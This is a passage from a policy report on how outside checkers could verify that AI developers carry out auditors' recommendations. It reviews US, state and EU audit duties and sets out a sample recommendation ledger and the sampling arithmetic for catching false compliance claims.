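| Analysis | Quarterly observations | Estimated change in bank lending | Distinguishable from zero? |
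|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 656 | −14% | Yes |
| Same observations, without economic controls | 656 | −14% | Yes |
| Many more countries, without economic controls | 2,680 | −2% to −3% | No |
| Many more countries, with missing economic data estimated | 2,500 | +5% | No |

The original analysis left out every observation with missing economic data, which reduced the number of listed countries from 47 to ten. Removing the economic controls barely changed the result for those ten, so the controls weren't producing the 14%. Adding the other countries made most of the effect disappear.

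This null result is hard to reconcile with an average loss of 14%, but a smaller loss remains possible, since the margin of error for the third analysis runs from a fall of about 6% to a rise of about 1%. Case-Ruchala and Nance also found no significant loss of foreign direct investment, incoming portfolio investment or World Bank aid. They suggest that banks learn little from the list because they consult many other lists and buy detailed profiles of individual clients.

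*Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) found that listing was associated with some economic harm, mostly between 2008 and 2015, and with some gains. It also describes how governments used the prospect of economic damage to weaken opposition to new laws, and how businesses and campaigners used it to press governments. Fear of economic losses could therefore have produced reforms even if the actual losses were small.

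Case-Ruchala and Nance call this a "rational myth", a term from Meyer and Rowan. An index of AI companies might benefit from a similar fear if executives believed that customers or investors would punish a low grade. But they may stop worrying if they see a competitor get a low grade and suffer no consequences.

### Testing a handful of companies

A lottery like Gujarat's would reveal little about the few companies that develop the most advanced AI. Suppose a regulator chose three of six developers at random for closer checking. There are 20 ways to choose the three, so even if the checks had no effect, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that the chosen three would all do better than the other three. A smaller difference would be even more likely to arise by chance.

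A reviewer could instead randomise recommendations. It could follow up on a randomly chosen half of a long list after six months, and later check how many in each half had been implemented. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in implementation from 50% to 70%, it would need nearly 100 recommendations in each half. The Future of Life Institute's 30 key recommendations would be too few, but the Oversight Board's 300 or more would have been enough if Meta had treated each one independently.

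An experiment in which a reviewer follows up on only half of its recommendations to a company probably wouldn't show whether follow-up raises implementation overall. A company that knew which recommendations would be followed up could move staff to those and neglect the rest. The followed-up half would then do better even if the total amount of work stayed the same. The reviewer could reduce this problem by keeping the selection secret until the follow-up, but it would then be testing surprise checks instead of announced ones.

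Back-checks also work less well when there are few items to check. In Gujarat, if an auditor falsified 20 readings, the colleges had about a 99% chance of repeating at least one of them, assuming they picked each reading independently. If an AI developer claimed to have carried out ten recommendations and three of the claims were false, a random check of 20% would cover only two claims and have a 53% chance of including a false one. With so few claims, it makes more sense to check all the important ones.

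| Design feature | Best evidence | Strength | Use with a few AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | A central fund was part of the Gujarat package | Good for the package; almost none for payment alone | Possible, but a few large developers might supply most of the money, so someone else should control it |
| Who assigns the reviewer | Random assignment was part of the Gujarat package | Good for the package; almost none for assignment alone | Limited by the small number of qualified reviewers and by developers' control over access |
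| Return visits | Random inspections in California reduced injuries, but the study didn't test second visits; the torture research found correlations | Good for inspections with penalties; weak for unannounced or repeated visits | Useful for company procedures; visits must be quick if they concern a particular model |
| Back-checks | Part of the Gujarat package, with tentative evidence of a separate effect | Good for the package; limited for back-checks alone | Well suited to claims that another reviewer can retest; check all the important claims |
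| Publicity | FATF's listed countries adopted laws much faster; reporting on torture was associated with less of it | Fairly good for new laws when combined with specific demands; weak for results | Depends on whether customers, investors or governments react |
| Penalties | Regulators could impose them in Gujarat and California, but neither study tested them separately | Weak for penalties alone | Most recommendations to developers carry none, so the Gujarat and California results may overstate what checks would achieve |

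## Current audit duties of AI developers and how their answers could be checked

The Gujarat plants had to accept an auditor every year, and the regulator could cut off their electricity. AI developers now have some legal duties, and several have promised to hire auditors. To track recommendations, we need to know whether each law or promise requires the developer to reply to an outside recommendation, sets a deadline for the reply, makes the reply public, and has someone check it later. The EU's Digital Services Act meets all four requirements for large platforms, but none of the main texts written for AI developers meets all four.

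### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

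The companies agreed to four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). First, each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds. Third, an independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

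This is better than a promise to "consider" an auditor's advice, because specific people are responsible for making sure repairs happen. But those people sit on the company's own board, and only its staff check the repairs afterward. None of the four layers requires the auditor to confirm a repair or the company to publish the auditor's recommendations.

The accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed to some on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

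| Deadline | What each company should have done by then |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety, engaged an outside auditor, and said how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for the controls and, if possible, had independent board members meet to discuss whether it is keeping to the accord |

These dates are mostly for preparation. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. If a company hires its auditor in late December, its board committee will probably meet before there is an audit report to read. The commitment to that meeting is also weak. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026), the companies agree to hire an auditor but promise only that they "will aim to" have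 the committee meet.

Duball reports that the government announced no way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Trump also told reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", although the companies had just agreed to pay an auditor to do roughly that.

The federal government has a separate, voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, which supports an executive order of 2 June. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether participating companies must answer the government's recommendations.

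Congress could make some of this compulsory. The *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July, would provide for federal oversight of frontier AI, and its full name includes "Independent Evaluation". But at the end of September, Duball described Congress as at an impasse over AI and Trump as opposed to federal legislation.

### California and New York

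California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

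As enacted, California's SB 53 requires neither an independent audit nor a reply to an evaluator's recommendations. But a dishonest reply could break the law, which prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company knowingly made a false claim that it had installed a safeguard against bioweapons, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to have all of the law's duties, so the publicity would probably hurt more than the fine.

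SB 53 could also make a voluntary promise enforceable. If a large developer wrote in its framework that it would answer every evaluator's recommendation within 60 days, failing to do so would violate the law, because the developer has to follow its published framework. It could still remove the promise later, but it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing changes with the legislature that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers. The act doesn't require developers to answer outside recommendations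 either, but a permanent office with its own staff could ask about them year after year, which a coroner can't do.

### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce systemic risks (roughly, risks of large-scale harm) and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them, including by demanding changes to a model.

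The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can then ask the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a company that fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the company offers commitments during talks with the Commission, the Commission can make them binding. A company that accepted a recommendation this way would then be legally required to carry it out.

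An evaluator such as METR has none of these powers. However, the act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts that can formally alert the Commission to a systemic risk. If a company ignored an evaluator's advice, the evaluator could take its evidence to the panel, though neither the panel nor the Commission would have to act on it.

The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes one way for companies to meet their duties under the act. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under the safety and security chapter, companies should have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. A company is exempt from this in some cases, including when it has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator.

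Companies that signed the chapter also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. They normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They have to publish only summaries, and only where that helps assess or reduce systemic risks. Regulators may therefore know much more than the public about how a company responded to its evaluators.

| Text | Reply to outside recommendations | Deadline | Publication | Return check |
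|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | None to outsiders; the board ensures repairs | For hiring an auditor, but not for the audit or repairs | None required for audit reports | By the company's internal team |
| SB 53 | None | For reporting incidents and changes to the framework | Framework and model reports, with redactions | None for recommendations |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None | For reporting incidents | Similar to SB 53 | None for recommendations, though a state office will oversee developers |
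| EU AI Act | Only to the Commission's own requests | None fixed in the act for repairs | None required for the company's response | The Commission can test the model again |
| EU code of practice | None to evaluators individually | For updating reports to the AI Office | Summaries, where needed | By the company, in its updated report |

### Contracts between developers and evaluators

An evaluator can ask for its contract to include the missing duties. So far, developers and evaluators have negotiated mainly over money, access and publication. METR has previously declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations but accepted free use of their models and computing credits. OpenAI's published terms let the company block publication. By November 2026, Anthropic had replaced its veto over METR's work with a right to redact.

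METR's better terms let it say more about what it found, but an evaluator that is free to publish may still get no answer to its recommendations. A few sentences in the contract could require the developer to reply to each recommendation within, say, 30 days, and allow the evaluator to publish the reply beside its own assessment. The contract could also give the evaluator access for one return visit, on a date fixed in advance or at the launch of the next model, whichever came first. The original contract needs to include this visit because a developer that disliked the first report would have little reason to allow another visit.

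### Four levels of assurance

The White House accord requires an auditor to assess whether controls are working, but "audit" could mean a week reading documents or a year inside the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lowest, AAL-1, the auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and must accept much of what the company says without checking it. The middle levels give auditors more access than AAL-1 and rely less on the company's word. At the highest, AAL-4, checking is continuous and should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

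Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They also want auditors to look beyond individual models to the whole organisation, including how it uses models internally, protects its information and makes safety decisions. This matters for governance recommendations because an auditor who only tests the released model can find out whether a filter works, but not whether executives overruled the safety committee before launch.

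A checker could attach the same levels to its verdicts. "Done, AAL-1" would mean that the checker found the developer's evidence convincing but had limited means of detecting a lie. A company might, however, advertise that it "passed an independent audit" and leave out the level. The accord's signatories could hire the least demanding auditor they can find and still meet the December deadline.

### Cost, secrecy and a small pool of auditors

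Deep audits take a lot of skilled work. METR's assessment of how far AI had sped up Anthropic's research took 11 weeks and covered only one subject. A single team could not do one such assessment a year at each of the six companies that signed the accord, because that would take 66 weeks. Auditing every model at that depth would be harder still. At 11 weeks each, GPT-5.5 and the four newer models that OpenAI had documented by the end of October would take one team over a year.

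Cost is a weaker objection to following up on recommendations, because the checker already knows what to look for. Retrying AISI's GPT-5.5 jailbreak on a repaired model, for example, would presumably take less than the six hours AISI needed to develop it. Checking a new rule for the safety committee might take an afternoon with the right documents. Developers could also share the cost of checks that concern all of them, and smaller companies could get lighter duties, as they do under SB 53.

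Protecting developers' secrets is a more serious problem. An auditor who has seen how several developers train their models would have information that competitors and hackers want. Developers can reduce the danger by having auditors work on company computers and take no copies, but then the auditors depend on the company to show them everything relevant. Auditors could reduce this dependence by choosing files from a complete index, and by interviewing staff separately, as METR did at Anthropic.

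Too few people can audit AI developers, and six companies have promised to hire auditors by the same date. The shortage makes it harder for auditors to be independent. If one firm audited all six companies for similar fees, losing a client over a harsh report would cost it about a sixth of its income. In Gujarat, auditors chosen and paid by the plants they audited often reported false results. Brundage and colleagues call for rapid growth in the number of auditors and credible oversight of them. These aims may conflict for a while, since the quickest way to find people who understand frontier models is to recruit them from the companies they would audit.

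### A ledger of five recommendations

Whoever does the checking needs somewhere to record it. Suppose an evaluator sends an AI developer five recommendations in February 2027, when its main model is called M1. The evaluator gives each one a weight from 1 to 3 according to the risk it addresses, before the developer replies. A checker looks at the developer's claims in March and again in June, after a new model, M2, has replaced M1. The ledger in June might look like this:

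| Recommendation | Risk weight | Developer's label | Evidence shown | Checker's label | Model version | Recheck by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Block a family of attacks that gets the model to write malware | 3 | Done | Logs for M1; checker repeated the attacks on M2 | Not done (done on M1 in March) | M2 | 15 July 2027 |
| 2. Stop executives from overruling the safety committee on launches | 3 | Done | Confidential rules and minutes | Done | Applies to all | 1 June 2028 |
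| 3. Have outsiders repeat the main biology test | 2 | Already done | Outside report on an older model | Not done | M0 | 1 September 2027 |
| 4. Publish how often the model refuses harmful requests | 1 | Done | Public web page | Done | M2 | 1 December 2027 |
| 5. Restrict which staff can copy the model weights | 3 | Done | None, for security reasons | Can't tell | M2 | 1 August 2027 |

The developer can say it has done all five. The checker has confirmed two of the five (40%), or 4 of the 12 points by weight (33%). If the developer is right about the fifth, the weighted score will be 58%. The checker should publish both figures.

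In March, the checker had confirmed the first recommendation too, so the weighted score was already 58% without the fifth. It fell to 33% because the developer released a model that the old attacks worked on. The developer may have been honest when it wrote "done", which was true of M1. Without the column for model versions, readers would see the March label and reasonably assume it described the model they were using in June.

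The third recommendation has a similar problem. Outsiders did repeat the biology test, but on M0, which was less capable than M1. The developer could argue that the result still applies, but it would need to show why, for example by demonstrating that M2 does no better than M0 on related tests.

The recheck dates depend on how quickly each item can change. The attacks need retesting within weeks and at every launch, while the committee's rules can wait a year unless the company changes its leadership or structure. For the second recommendation, the checker also needs to look at what happens in practice. If the committee objects to a launch in October, the checker should find out what happened next without waiting for June.

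The checker should keep old entries when it adds new ones. If the June label replaced the March label, readers would learn that the first recommendation wasn't done, but not that the developer had fixed the problem and then lost the fix. A lost fix suggests a different remedy, such as running the old attacks automatically before each release.

### How to grade a confidential item

The second recommendation in the ledger has a public label, but its evidence is secret. The developer and the checker could arrange this in five steps.

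1. Before the developer starts work, they agree on questions with yes-or-no answers. Do the written rules prevent executives from launching a model over the committee's objection? Do the minutes of every launch since the change show that the company followed those rules?
2. The checker reads the rules and minutes at the company's offices. It chooses which launches to examine from a full list.
3. The checker answers the questions and assigns the label.
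4. The developer may ask the checker to remove confidential details from its explanation, but can't change the label.
5. The checker publishes the label, the questions, the kinds of documents it read, the date and the assurance level. If the developer withheld something important, the checker says so.

Readers learn that the company changed its rules and followed them, but not which launches the committee discussed. If the developer refuses to let the checker publish any label, the ledger should show "verdict blocked by developer", because an empty space could mean that nobody had looked.

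The developer should also keep the documents so that a second checker can examine them later. SB 53 similarly requires a company that redacts its safety documents to keep the full versions for five years. The first checker can record each file's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, so that the second can detect alterations. Any change to the file would almost certainly produce a different code. A matching hash would show only that both checkers saw the same file, and the minutes could still have been false from the start.

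The fifth recommendation, on access to the model weights, could go through the same process. A checker could compare the list of staff with access against the rule and watch someone without permission try to copy a harmless test file. The checker would publish only "done" or "not done". Security is a good reason to keep the list from the public, but a much weaker one for withholding it from a vetted checker who never takes a copy.

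### How many claims to check

A checker can examine all five items in the ledger, but a developer that has answered several evaluators might have 20 claims of "done". Suppose four of the 20 are false and the checker has time for only five. If it picks five at random, the chance of finding at least one false claim is

1 − C(16,5) ÷ C(20,5) = 1 − 4,368 ÷ 15,504 ≈ 72%.

C(20,5) is the number of ways to choose five claims out of 20, and C(16,5) is the number of ways to choose five from the 16 true ones. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that all five are true, about 28%. The probability changes a great deal with the number of false claims and the size of the sample:

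| False claims among 20 | Check 3 | Check 5 | Check 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 28% | 45% | 76% |
| 4 | 51% | 72% | 96% |

A small sample is therefore reasonably good at catching a developer that often makes false claims, but poor at finding a single false claim. If all five sampled claims are true, the checker still can't conclude that the other 15 are.

The 72% figure assumes that every claim is equally likely to be selected. If the developer chooses the five claims, or learns in advance which ones the checker will pick, it can make sure that those five are true, leaving no chance of finding a false one. The developer therefore has to commit to all 20 labels before the checker draws the sample, and then provide evidence for every claim drawn. If it can say that an awkward claim is too confidential and offer another, the sample is no longer random.

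The calculation also assumes that the checker recognises every false claim it examines. This is realistic if the claim concerns a missing web page, but optimistic if it concerns a safeguard that fails only against a skilled attacker. If the checker had a 50% chance of recognising each false claim it examined, the 72% would fall to about 43%. Spending longer on each claim might then be more useful than checking more of them.

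Finally, the formula treats all false claims alike. A false claim about access to model weights is far more serious than one about a missing graph, so a checker may want to examine every important claim and sample the rest. Suppose six of the 20 claims are important and the checker has time for nine. It could check all six and pick three of the other 14 at random. It would then be certain to examine any false claim among the important six, but if all four false claims were among the other 14, it would have a 67% chance of finding at least one, compared with 93% if it had picked all nine at random from the 20. That seems worthwhile if the checker has judged the claims' importance roughly right. If it finds a false claim among the three, it should also check the remaining 11, since the developer's claims have become less reliable.
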